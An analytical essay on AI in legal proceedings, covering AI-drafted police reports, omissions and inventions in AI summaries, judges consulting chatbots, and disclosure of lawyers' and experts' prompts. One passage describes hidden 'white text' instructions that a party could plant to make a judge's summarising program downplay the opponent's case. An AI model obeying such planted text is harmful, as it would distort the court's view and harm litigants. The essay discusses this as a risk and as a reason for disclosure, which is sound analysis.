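The criminologist Ian T. Adams and colleagues (2026) gave 80 police reports to 92 supervisors, who had been responsible for approving such reports for an average of nearly 22 years. Officers had written 20 of the reports with the AI tool Draft One, according to the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation. The supervisors were not told which ones, and when asked to guess they did no better than chance. They rated the AI reports lower on accuracy, by about as much as a fall from the 50th percentile to the 36th, but their ratings of overall quality showed no reliable difference.

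This is moderate evidence at best that the AI reports were less accurate. The supervisors rated how accurate a report seemed rather than checking it against the footage. The accuracy result (p = 0.038) was also one of six comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one result this strong is about one in five. The other five pointed the same way, but someone who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything.

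In the study, supervisors rated the AI reports as less complete but approved them at the same rate as the others, about 22%. This finding is more worrying for a defendant, because it suggests that a department should not expect supervisors to catch much of what the audio missed.

These tools are sold mainly as a way to save time, but the evidence that they do is mixed. An earlier randomised trial by Adams's team found that Draft One saved no time. According to EFF, some police departments report no real savings, while others praise the program.

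Hertfordshire police in England tried a program called ADA that wrote witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, list details that the program invented. One statement said the weather was clear and there were "no obstructions to my view", though the witness had mentioned neither. If the identification were disputed, a defence lawyer would want to test those facts.

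The evaluators also compared AI and officer versions of the same interview. In the officer's version, a man put his hands around the witness's neck but "didn't squeeze", and had knocked the phone out of the witness's hand the day before. In the AI version, he was "attempting to strangle me", and he took the phone and disconnected the call. The officer gave exact dates, while the AI wrote "On a Sunday morning". Only the recording could show which version was closer to the witness's words, and the answer might affect the charge.

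These results come from the program's first version and from small samples of 14 AI statements and eight human ones, drawn from test transcripts and closed cases. The developers removed many of the invented details as the trial went on. Officers liked being able to look at the witness instead of typing, and one with dyslexia reported saving a lot of time. But each incident took an estimated 18.5 minutes longer with ADA.

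Part of the extra work came from disclosure. Unlike American users of Draft One, the Hertfordshire officers had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement if a case went to court. The evaluators expected this to add at least three documents to a case. The officers' experience suggests that police can keep and hand over drafts, though doing so takes staff time.

Requiring an officer to confirm that a draft matches their memory assumes that reading the draft doesn't change that memory. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested this with 432 people. Participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, then, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details damaged their memory of the incident and changed how they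 saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

Watching the body-camera footage, or actively looking for errors, largely reduced the harm. An officer who was at the scene may resist false details better than someone who only read about it, but the results still support requiring officers to watch the footage before they sign. Some may be unable to, because officers in a newly created user role can read Axon's transcripts but not play the recordings unless an administrator changes the setting. They would then be checking the draft against the same transcript it was generated from.

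### California and Utah

California's Senate Bill 524 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a report written with AI must name every program used and include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the department must also keep an audit trail identifying who used the AI, and the draft does not count as the officer's own statement.

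The duty to keep drafts had the most practical effect of any provision. EFF had pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply, and Axon says in its guide that the new feature is meant to support such laws. A defence lawyer in California can now compare the first draft with the signed report and see which sentences the officer left unchanged.

California's law defines a first draft as a document "produced solely by AI", so a department could argue that a draft containing an officer's dictated notes falls outside the definition. That reading would defeat the law's purpose, and a court might well reject it, but keeping the notes as well as the draft would avoid the argument.

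Utah's Senate Bill 180 requires a disclaimer on reports written with AI and a certification from the officer, according to EFF, but does not require police to keep the draft. A disclaimer would alert the defence in the stabbing case to ask for the recording, but would not show whether the software or the officer had left out the witness's doubt. In Wyoming, where police in three cities were testing AI tools in August 2026, no law required police to label such reports or keep the drafts.

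### Summaries of interviews, phones and case files

AI also condenses material that nobody has time to read in full. Code Four, a rival to Axon, sells a product that combines phone downloads, call logs, jail records, body-camera footage and case files. Detectives can ask it questions about this material, and it can draft warrants and files for prosecutors. In Britain, PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines language models that summarise police case files when one officer hands a case to another. It recommends testing them on real police records, because tidy artificial data may hide their faults. Defence lawyers use similar software on body-camera footage.

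The most likely fault in an AI summary is an omission. Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine, where models also turn long files into short accounts that people act on. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites two studies. In one, clinicians reviewed 147 AI summaries of patients' charts and found 46 omissions and five invented facts. In the other, from 2025, 47% of the emergency-department summaries written by GPT-4, an older model, left something out and 42% contained something invented.

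The first study had about one omission for every three summaries. At the same rates, a file of 30 summarised witness interviews would contain about nine omissions and one invention. These figures are not an estimate for police work, where the recordings are noisier and what matters depends on the charge, but they suggest that lawyers should spend more of their checking time looking for omissions than for inventions.

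Omissions in a summary are harder to find than invented statements. A lawyer can check a suspicious statement by looking for it in the source, but to find what is missing, they have to read the whole source, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) tries to reduce this work for depositions, the sworn questioning of witnesses before a trial, by pointing out possible omissions and unsupported claims to the person checking the summary.

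A second AI used to check a summary may not catch omissions unless its instructions cover them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined a program that a company used to check AI-written clinical notes. The program was instructed not to treat missing information as an error or flag it. A vendor could honestly report a low error rate from a checker like that while its summaries left out important facts, so a lawyer should ask what the checker counted as an error.

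Words can also be lost in transcription, before any summary is written. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) ran two speech-recognition models on body-camera audio, and each transcript lacked more than a third of the content in the other (34.3% and 39.6%). Some of that gap may be repeated text rather than lost speech, because both models produced hundreds of repeated lines per transcript. Even so, a draft report that matches its transcript perfectly may miss much of what people said.

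*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) points out that an omission can weaken a strong case or strengthen a weak one. The second is more dangerous for a defendant. Suppose one of 40,000 messages on a phone places the accused in another town. If an AI summary leaves that message out, the prosecutor may not know there is anything favourable to disclose. The defence may receive the whole download and still miss the message, especially if it searches with a similar program. A judge who relied on the summary would miss it too.

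### Enhanced video

Software can add detail to images as well as to text. Enhancement programs sharpen a blurred video by predicting detail that the camera did not capture. In *State v. Puloka*, the judge excluded an enhanced video, objecting that peers could not review the process. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but the same objection would apply to any program whose additions nobody can separate from the original.

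If the original footage exists, an enhanced video is easier to challenge than a police report with no surviving draft, because the opposing side can play both versions and ask the expert to explain each difference. Jurors may still remember the sharper version rather than the original.

### Witnesses who rehearse with a chatbot

AI can also influence a witness's account before the witness reaches court. The English Court of Appeal dealt with this in *R v FGD* (2026), which arose from a rape trial in Lewes. The complainant was the only prosecution witness. After a day of cross-examination about where they had been on the night in question, the complainant went home and found screenshots to support their answer. The judge granted the defence's request for a full download of the phone.

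The download contained two documents, which summarised the complainant's account and then listed 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. According to the introduction, the material would show the complainant "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The complainant explained that they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court.

English law forbids coaching witnesses. In one case, the defence argued that cross-examination could not separate the complainant's own evidence from what the documents had suggested. The trial judge halted the case because he thought a fair trial had become impossible.

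The Court of Appeal reversed his decision on 4 June 2026 and ordered a retrial. Lady Justice May gave two main reasons. First, the complainant's main evidence was a police interview, apparently recorded years before the complainant used AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. Second, coaching normally happens in private, but here everything the AI had provided was on record and the jury could read it.

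The first reason is stronger. The recorded interview gives the jury an account that the AI could not have influenced, and the defence can compare every later answer with it. The second is only partly convincing, because the judges acknowledged they did not know what prompts the complainant had used. A jury could read the suggested answers without learning what the complainant had asked for, or whether earlier versions differed. The defence also did not accept that AI had written the documents.

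An honest witness may also absorb a suggestion without noticing. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery and had them write witness statements with GPT. Some used the ordinary version and others a version that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour after finishing their statements, those who had used the ordinary version judged the intruder more harshly than the others did. The experiment had no group that wrote without AI, so it shows that the tool's design matters, but not whether an unaided witness would have done better.

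The Court of Appeal said that everyone should firmly discourage witnesses, for either side, from using AI to prepare their evidence, and that in an extreme case a judge might have to exclude it. The court also warned complainants that using AI could expose more of their phones to investigation. It invited police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules to consider regulating the use of AI in criminal cases. The judges expected more cases like this one, though in others the defence may never find out that a witness used AI. In this case the defence learned of these documents only because the complainant had brought screenshots to court.

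## What happens when a judge consults AI outside the hearing?

In *R v FGD*, a phone download revealed the complainant's AI documents, but parties have no comparable way to find out what a judge has asked a chatbot. Rules on where judges may get their information long predate AI and already cover part of the problem.

### The limits on a judge's private sources

The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, restricts private (*ex parte*) communications with a judge about a pending case. The code also forbids judges to investigate the facts themselves, as the trial judge did with Google in *State v. Rankin*. Judges may consider only the evidence presented and facts open to judicial notice, which means accepting a fact without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Under Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, such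 a fact must be generally known in the area or come from a source of unquestionable accuracy, such as a calendar. A party who asks in time is entitled to be heard on whether the judge should accept it.

Judges have more freedom to research the law than the facts. They look up precedents that neither side cited, and they discuss cases with their law clerks, who are usually young lawyers hired to research and draft. A clerk may not bring the judge new facts about the case. The Model Code requires a judge who wants written advice on the law from an outside expert to notify the parties and give them a chance to respond.

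An AI tool can do the work of any of these sources, depending on the question. A judge who asks it to find every mention of a contract in the trial record is using it as a clerk, and one who asks what a word means is using it as a dictionary. But if the judge asks whether a parked car gets dangerously hot with its windows open a few inches, the answer is evidence from a source that neither side can question. The judge has then gone outside the record, whether or not a program can "communicate" or be a witness.

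### How many judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey sent to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so daily or weekly. Respondents preferred tools built into legal databases, although 28.6% had used ChatGPT.

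When asked about particular tasks in the survey, 30% of judges reported using AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents, which includes searching them and asking questions about them. Five of 110 judges used it to inform decisions, and two to make them.

On the same question, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using one of the tools. They may have forgotten, or thought that occasional use did not count. Any duty to disclose would have the same problem, because it depends on judges noticing that they have used AI.

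Judges also set the rules for their staff, and these vary widely:

| Policy on AI use by staff | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |
| No staff | 4.6% |

Some judges did not know whether their clerks used AI. One judge used no AI tools, but their spouse did and passed on "research findings".

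The researchers' margin of error of about nine percentage points covers only random sampling error. It assumes that the 390 judges who did not reply resemble the 112 who did. If none of the 390 had used AI, the share of the whole sample that had used it would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey is stronger evidence that many federal judges use AI than that most of them do. Only six appeals judges replied, and the survey left out state judges, who make up most of the American judiciary.

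### Summaries of the record

Judge Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, has tested how well AI handles a trial record. In *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025), he used the record of a challenge to a Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He loaded it into Merlin, a program that finds relevant passages and has a language model write an answer with links to them.

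The judge asked Merlin, an AI tool, to describe curbside voting, which is for people who cannot safely enter a polling place. An intern who summarised one witness's testimony on the same topic from one day reported that voters often wait for an election worker and that the process can take 45 minutes or more. Merlin's answer took seconds and drew on several witnesses. It included testimony that curbside voting was as secure as voting inside, but left out the wait and the 45 minutes. In a lawsuit about obstacles to voting, the plaintiffs would have wanted the judge to know about the delay, and following Merlin's links would not have revealed it.

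Rodriguez used the summary as a starting point for reviewing the evidence and thought the intern's version would have been more useful in an opinion. His chambers could safely use the summary this way because they had sat through the trial. A judge who knew the record less well would be more likely to miss whatever the program left out.

In his second experiment, Rodriguez had Merlin draft findings of fact on one claim after he had published his own. The claim concerned limits on paid canvassing in the presence of a mail ballot. Merlin's first draft was 12 pages long, but only two or three were relevant, and it discussed parties the court had dismissed from the case. It also applied the legal standard that the plaintiffs had proposed. Rodriguez had chosen the same standard, but he suspected that Merlin had used it only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. If he was right, a party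 with more lawyers could influence the output of a judge's software by writing more.

A much longer prompt produced ten pages of specific and accurate examples. In it, Rodriguez asked for "factual conclusions showing how" the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech, which the plaintiffs had to prove. He acknowledged that he had to build judgments and assumptions into the prompt. This did no harm in a test he ran after the ruling. Lawyers can object when opposing counsel asks a witness a question that assumes a disputed fact. In an undecided case, the defendants would have had similarly good reason to object to this prompt, but they could not have done so without seeing it.

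In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal, an English tax judge, had to decide whether the tax authority should disclose more documents to eleven appellants. About £15 million in tax was at stake. At the end of his decision, he said he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, through the judiciary's secure system, to summarise the documents. He had treated the summaries as a first draft, checked them, and done no legal research with AI.

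McNall thought the application suited AI because the arguments were all in writing, he had heard no evidence, and nobody's honesty was in dispute. The parties could compare his account of their arguments with what they had written, which is a better check than most litigants get on a summary. But they learned about the AI only when they received the decision, so their main remaining way to complain was to appeal. In *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, the barrister McGurk found the postscript disclosing the AI use more remarkable than the ruling.

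### Word meanings and hot cars

Asking AI what a word means is closer to ordinary legal research. Colorado Lawyer (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, did this in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an insurance dispute that raised the question of what "landscaping" means. Dictionaries had not given him a clear test, so he had a clerk ask ChatGPT, and found the answer "less nutty than I had feared". He returned to the subject in *United States v. Deleon*, where a robber's sentence could be longer if pointing a gun at a cashier without touching him counted as having "physically restrained" him.

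Newsom disclosed these experiments with AI in concurring opinions, which do not bind later courts. But for the parties, a chatbot differs from a dictionary because its answer can change with the wording of the question, and somewhat from one run to the next. Lawyers who cite a dictionary in their briefs know that the judge will find the same entry.

The judges in *Ross v. United States* (D.C. Court of Appeals, 2025) demonstrated both problems. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car on a 98°F (37°C) day with the windows open a few inches. Firefighters let the dog out before Ross returned, an hour and twenty minutes after she had left. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. The appeals court reversed the conviction 2–1 because nobody had measured the temperature inside the car and an animal control officer had thought the dog looked fine.

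Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, partly on grounds of common sense, which he tested by asking ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in those conditions was harmful. The answer began with "Yes", as did the slightly different answers his three law clerks got to the same question. He then asked about the facts of an older case, in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd in the cold, and the answer amounted to "it depends". Deahl stressed that ChatGPT was not a good proxy for common knowledge.

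The majority replied by putting its own question to ChatGPT. An earlier decision had held that the evidence in that case did not prove a ten-year-old Dodge was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT put the likely value of such a car at $3,000 to $5,000, which suggested that a confident answer from it was a poor guide to what prosecutors had proved. Deahl asked again, adding the words "beyond a reasonable doubt", and got an answer consistent with the earlier decision. The majority and Deahl had each found support in ChatGPT by choosing the question, and neither Ross's lawyer nor the prosecutors had any say in the wording.

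The majority also cited an outside source, a government web page on shade, to suggest that the inside of the car might have been as cool as 73°F. Deahl replied that nobody has ever opened a car parked on a hot street and felt a gust of refreshing air. The majority then said that it did not rely on its web sources and had cited them only to show that common sense can mislead. It added that "adversarial testing at trial could well have debunked them". Such testing could well have debunked ChatGPT's answers too. An expert witness could have told the court how quickly a partly shaded car heats up, and Ross's lawyer could have asked about the windows.

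Judge John Howard agreed with the majority and wrote separately about AI. He approved of both colleagues' queries because they had used the tool to think harder about the case without delegating the decision to it. His main worry was confidentiality. A judge who uploads briefs to a chatbot before the court announces who will hear a case could reveal who the judges are, and a draft opinion could leak the same way. He said less about whether the parties should get a chance to respond to the AI's output.

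### Rulings that courts had to withdraw

In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after their staff used AI. Judge Julien Neals's opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed invented quotations to court opinions and to the defendants, according to ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*. FedScoop reports that Neals attributed the errors to an intern who had used ChatGPT without permission or telling anyone. Neals had already prohibited generative AI in legal research and drafting, but only verbally, and has since put the policy in writing.

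On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order in a lawsuit over a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The order referred to allegations, parties and declarations (sworn written statements) that did not exist. In a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together public information from the case file, and that an early draft had gone out without the usual checks.

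The defendants noticed the errors and asked for a correction. Wingate replaced the order three days later and removed the original from public view so that no one would cite it. On 1 August he described the mistakes as "clerical". He gave his explanation about Perplexity in October, after Senator Charles Grassley had written to him. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff must attach printed copies of all cited cases.

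On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the preliminary injunction Wingate had granted the plaintiffs against the Mississippi law, and it ordered the case reassigned to another judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

The parties could catch Wingate's errors because they knew who was in the lawsuit and which declarations they had filed. They could spot an invented party, but they would have had much more trouble noticing that the software had missed a real declaration, since judges often leave evidence unmentioned for good reasons. One judge in the survey had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. If a judge relied on such a summary without naming the witness in the ruling, nobody outside the judge's chambers could discover the mistake.

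### What the official guidance requires

The federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all their judges eleven days after Wingate's order. As the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it to Grassley, the guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users verify everything it produces. It also recommends that users "consider whether" to disclose their use of AI, and to whom, so a judge who considers the question and tells nobody has followed this advice.

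England and Wales give judges more privacy. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges generally do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. McNall quoted similar words before choosing to describe his own preparatory work. The guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task, but advises against using AI for legal analysis or for finding law that the judge cannot check independently. Judges must also read the underlying documents themselves, which, if they comply, protects the parties more than a notice of AI use would.

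Under the English rules, if a judge suspects that a litigant without a lawyer has used a chatbot to prepare a document, the judge may ask about it and about what checks the litigant made. The litigant has no matching right to ask about the judge's use of AI.

Elsewhere the position depends on the court. Judge Herbert Dixon and colleagues warn American judges, in guidelines quoted in EDRM's *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, that local rules may require them to disclose AI use, consistent with their duty to avoid *ex parte* communication. California's judicial council lets each court adopt generative AI or ban it (Clough 2025, *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*). New York's interim policy took effect in October 2025 and covers all judges and court staff, including when they use personal devices for official work (CADE, *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI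 use*). The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that helps state judiciaries, has formed a rapid response team and a policy consortium on AI, as Howard mentioned in *Ross*.

### Should judges have to tell the parties?

The main argument for a duty to disclose AI use is that a person should have a chance to deny or explain the information a judge relies on, a principle the Supreme Court accepted in *Gardner v. Florida*. Lawyers who know that AI was involved also know what to look for, such as missing evidence or an invented quotation. The defendants before Judge Wingate didn't know, so they could correct the errors but could not ask whether the same tool had shaped the rest of his reasoning.

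Hidden text is another reason to tell the parties when a judge uses AI. The English guidance warns judges about "white text", meaning instructions in a document that a computer can read but a person cannot see. A dishonest party could use it to tell a summarising program to play down the other side's case. The opponent would have more reason to check for white text if they knew the judge used such a program.

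However, judges have never had to reveal their preparatory work. Former federal judge Shira Scheindlin told the ABA Journal that most judges have clerks research the law and write first drafts, which the parties do not see. A judge's prompts may reveal tentative thoughts that the judge later abandoned, and publishing them would invite appeals over the prompts rather than the decision. If the written reasons are sound and the record supports them, it may not matter who or what wrote the first draft.

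This argument is good for drafting but weaker for facts, because the written reasons may not show where a judge's belief came from. It also assumes that the judge has examined the draft critically, and Rodriguez warns that a judge can become "anchored" to an AI's answer.

The parties would also learn very little if judges had to disclose every use of AI. Legal databases and search engines now include AI, and several judges in the survey mentioned reading the AI answer that appears above their Google results. Wingate's chambers used a cite-checking tool with AI built in. If every ruling carried the same notice, lawyers would soon stop reading it. Judges might also avoid tools that could help them. Rodriguez argues that a ban would not protect anyone from a lazy judge, who can just as easily copy the winning side's brief.

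A sensible rule would depend on what the judge used AI for. A judge who wants to rely on an AI answer about a disputed fact should first put it to the parties. The Model Code's ban on independent investigation already leads to this result, so courts need only apply it to chatbots. A judge who uses AI to summarize evidence should name the tool and the task in the ruling, as McNall did, and keep the prompts and output in case an appeal court needs them. A judge need not disclose using AI to fix grammar, or to find cases that the judge then reads.

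Word meanings are harder to classify, because they are formally questions of law but can decide whether someone spends longer in prison. The safest course is to ask the parties for their views on the AI's answer before ruling, which would take a few days and a short brief from each side. This is faster in open court, where the judge can read out the answer and both lawyers can respond immediately. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli of Florida used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had come up.

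A disclosure rule would work only if judges knew what their own staff were doing. Judge Neals had banned AI from research and drafting, but his intern used it anyway. For reliable disclosure, a court would have to provide approved tools that record each query, and ask clerks to certify what they used before a draft reaches the judge.

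## Must lawyers and experts disclose their prompts and AI outputs?

Lawyers have a stronger claim than judges to keep their prompts private, because the other side can answer a lawyer's argument in open court. American law also protects material that a lawyer prepares for litigation, known as work product, and the protection is strongest for anything that reveals the lawyer's thinking. Expert witnesses have much less privacy, since the opposing side is entitled to know what their opinions rest on. In the leading rulings so far, judges have let lawyers keep their prompts private and made experts hand theirs over. They disagree about whether people who ask a chatbot about their own case must disclose those exchanges.

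### Lawyers who test a chatbot

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a group of writers accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their lawyers had asked ChatGPT about the books and attached some of its summaries to the complaint. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2024), the plaintiffs argued that the summaries were so accurate that the program must have retained knowledge of the books. OpenAI called these results "cherry-picked" and asked for the lawyers' account settings and the prompts and outputs they had left out.

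The missing results could have mattered a lot. If the lawyers got twelve accurate summaries from fifteen attempts, ChatGPT probably held detailed information about the books, but twelve from five hundred attempts would be much weaker evidence of that. A magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, ordered the authors to produce everything.

District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed that order in August 2024. She held that the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and contained the lawyers' opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT (eDiscovery Today, *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted*, 2024). She also held that the plaintiffs had not given up the protection by putting some results in their complaint, and that OpenAI could not overcome it merely because the other results would shed light on the case (Mealey's, *After Dismissing UCL Claim, Judge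 Relieves Plaintiffs Of ChatGPT Discovery*, 2024).

The ruling did little to limit OpenAI's ability to test the evidence. The authors had agreed to produce the prompts behind the summaries they attached (Washington Legal Foundation, 2025), and OpenAI could run those prompts on its own model as often as it liked. Federal civil procedure also lets lawyers consult several experts in private and call only the one who helps, so the judge gave lawyers who test chatbots roughly the same freedom. The argument for secrecy would be much weaker if a party told a jury that ChatGPT reproduces a book without saying how many attempts that took, because the number of attempts would then be part of the proof.

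### Clients who consult a chatbot

Bradley Heppner, an executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare reports on what he might argue in his defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. When FBI agents arrested him and searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude.

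In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's conversations with Claude. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer. The conversations were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had used Claude for the purpose of getting legal advice. He wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, like an accountant whom a lawyer brings in to help. He rejected the work product claim because the lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect their strategy.

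Rakoff announced that result in court on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later. Also on 10 February, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan refused to make Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in the civil lawsuit *Warner v. Gilbarco*, disclose how she had used AI in it. The defendants had asked after the deadline, and Patti thought the request improper anyway because it sought her own analysis of the case, according to The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Patti also rejected the argument that uploading material to ChatGPT gave up work-product protection. He said that AI programs "are tools, not persons" and that a contrary rule would destroy the protection in nearly every modern drafting environment.

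These two rulings conflict less than they seem to. A client usually loses attorney-client privilege by sharing the communication with any outsider, but a party usually loses work-product protection only when the material reaches an opponent or is likely to. Anthropic's right to disclose conversations could therefore defeat Heppner's claim to privilege without defeating Warner's claim to work-product protection. Warner was also representing herself. In *Morgan v. V2X* (March 2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado distinguished *Heppner* on that ground, writing that a person without a lawyer is "simultaneously the party and the advocate", as EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision* (2026) reports. A federal court in New Mexico adopted *Morgan*'s reasoning the following month.

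Judges disagree about whose thinking the work-product doctrine protects. Rakoff held that it exists to protect lawyers' mental processes, and he expressly declined to follow an earlier decision from his own district that had protected a client's own preparations. The federal rule for civil cases covers documents that a party or its lawyer prepares. Heppner's case was criminal, but McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls the work-product part of the ruling surprising. The ruling leaves a defendant who tries out arguments on a chatbot before seeing his lawyer with less protection than a civil litigant who has no lawyer.

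Disclosing Heppner's conversations with Claude did little to help test evidence, because nobody was offering Claude's output as proof. Prosecutors got an early view of his possible defence, and perhaps some admissions. The best argument for the ruling is that privileges keep relevant facts from the court, so judges interpret them narrowly, and a letter to a friend about the case would not have been protected either. But using a chatbot to work out questions for a lawyer is closer to making notes. Rakoff answered that a client keeps such notes private until the lawyer sees them, whereas Heppner had first shared his with a company.

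A litigant may have to name the AI tool he used even if his prompts and its outputs are protected from disclosure. In *Morgan*, the judge ordered the plaintiff to name any AI tool he had used with the other side's confidential documents, because he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy. The judge also barred him from putting such documents into a tool unless its provider was forbidden by contract to train on them and allowed him to delete them.

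Charlotin's online database of these rulings includes an English one that goes further than *Heppner*. In November 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals among other cases, observed that a lawyer who puts client letters into ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege. The phrase "public domain" is an overstatement, since strangers cannot normally read a ChatGPT conversation. The tribunal thought closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot did not carry this risk.

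Another case in the database bears more directly on cross-examination. In January 2026, during a deposition in a lawsuit against Delta Air Lines, Littiece Jones admitted she had ChatGPT open. She refused to say whether she was typing into it, claiming attorney-client privilege although she had no attorney. The court ordered her to answer without help from any AI platform or any other person. The privacy that protects a witness's preparation does not cover her answers, because the questioner is entitled to hear what the witness knows.

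### Experts who cannot show their work

In US federal civil cases, an expert whom a party hires to testify must serve a written report that sets out the expert's opinions, the basis and reasons for them, and the facts or data the expert considered. State rules vary, but lawyers everywhere need to know how an expert got from the facts to the conclusion in order to cross-examine them effectively.

Charles Ranson was an expert witness in a New York dispute about a family trust that had kept a house in the Bahamas. He calculated how much the trust would have earned if it had sold the house in 2004 and invested $250,000 in an index fund, and he checked his figures with Copilot. On the stand, he could not remember what he had asked Copilot, say what sources it had used or explain how it worked.

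In his decision in *Matter of Weber*, Schopf (2024) describes putting his own version of the question to Copilot on three court computers. He asked for the value of $250,000 invested in the same fund from the end of 2004 through January 2021.

| Court computer | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 |
| Second | $948,209.63 |
| Third | A little more than $951,000 |

Copilot's three answers differ by only about 0.3%, which Schopf acknowledged was not a large variation. Ranson had made much bigger mistakes. He started his calculation more than three years before the trust owned the house, and he left out the proceeds of its actual sale for $485,000. But the question has one correct answer once somebody sets the assumptions, such as whether to reinvest dividends. A spreadsheet would show those assumptions and give the same result every time. Ranson's figure differed from all three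 of Copilot's, and without his prompt nobody could tell why.

Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that courts should hold a *Frye* hearing on whether the relevant field accepts the method. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, Goldman says he thinks the special rule was unnecessary. He argues that an expert who calculates returns in Excel probably already has to hand over the spreadsheet, so a reminder to "show their work" would have been enough. Goldman is right about an expert's calculations, but a rule specific to AI also lets the opponent learn that there are prompts to ask for.

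An opponent can check whether the articles an expert cites exist without seeing the expert's prompts. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded Professor Jeff Hancock's declaration because it contained false citations that AI had produced. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) notes that the court did not fault him for using AI in his research. In August 2026, a Washington federal judge disposed of an army nurse's lawsuit over a supplement that she said contained amphetamines. According to Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit*, the judge concluded that a key expert had destroyed his credibility with a report containing false AI citations. In *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) warn other lawyers that the penalties range from a mild admonishment to complete exclusion.

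### "Show how 3M is 0% at fault"

In a 2026 trial in Houston, AI prompts revealed what was wrong with an expert's report. A factory explosion had killed three people in January 2020, and a group of plaintiffs accused 3M, which serviced the factory's gas detectors, of being partly responsible. 3M paid an engineer, Josh Autenrieth, $90,000 for an independent 30-page report.

According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), one of the plaintiffs' lawyers found a five-page "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. The deposition of the expert witness, Autenrieth, stopped for three hours while he collected 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reports that Autenrieth had asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" that defended 3M's standard of care and showed the company was "0% at fault". He also uploaded pictures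 of gas detection equipment and asked ChatGPT, "what am I looking at?"

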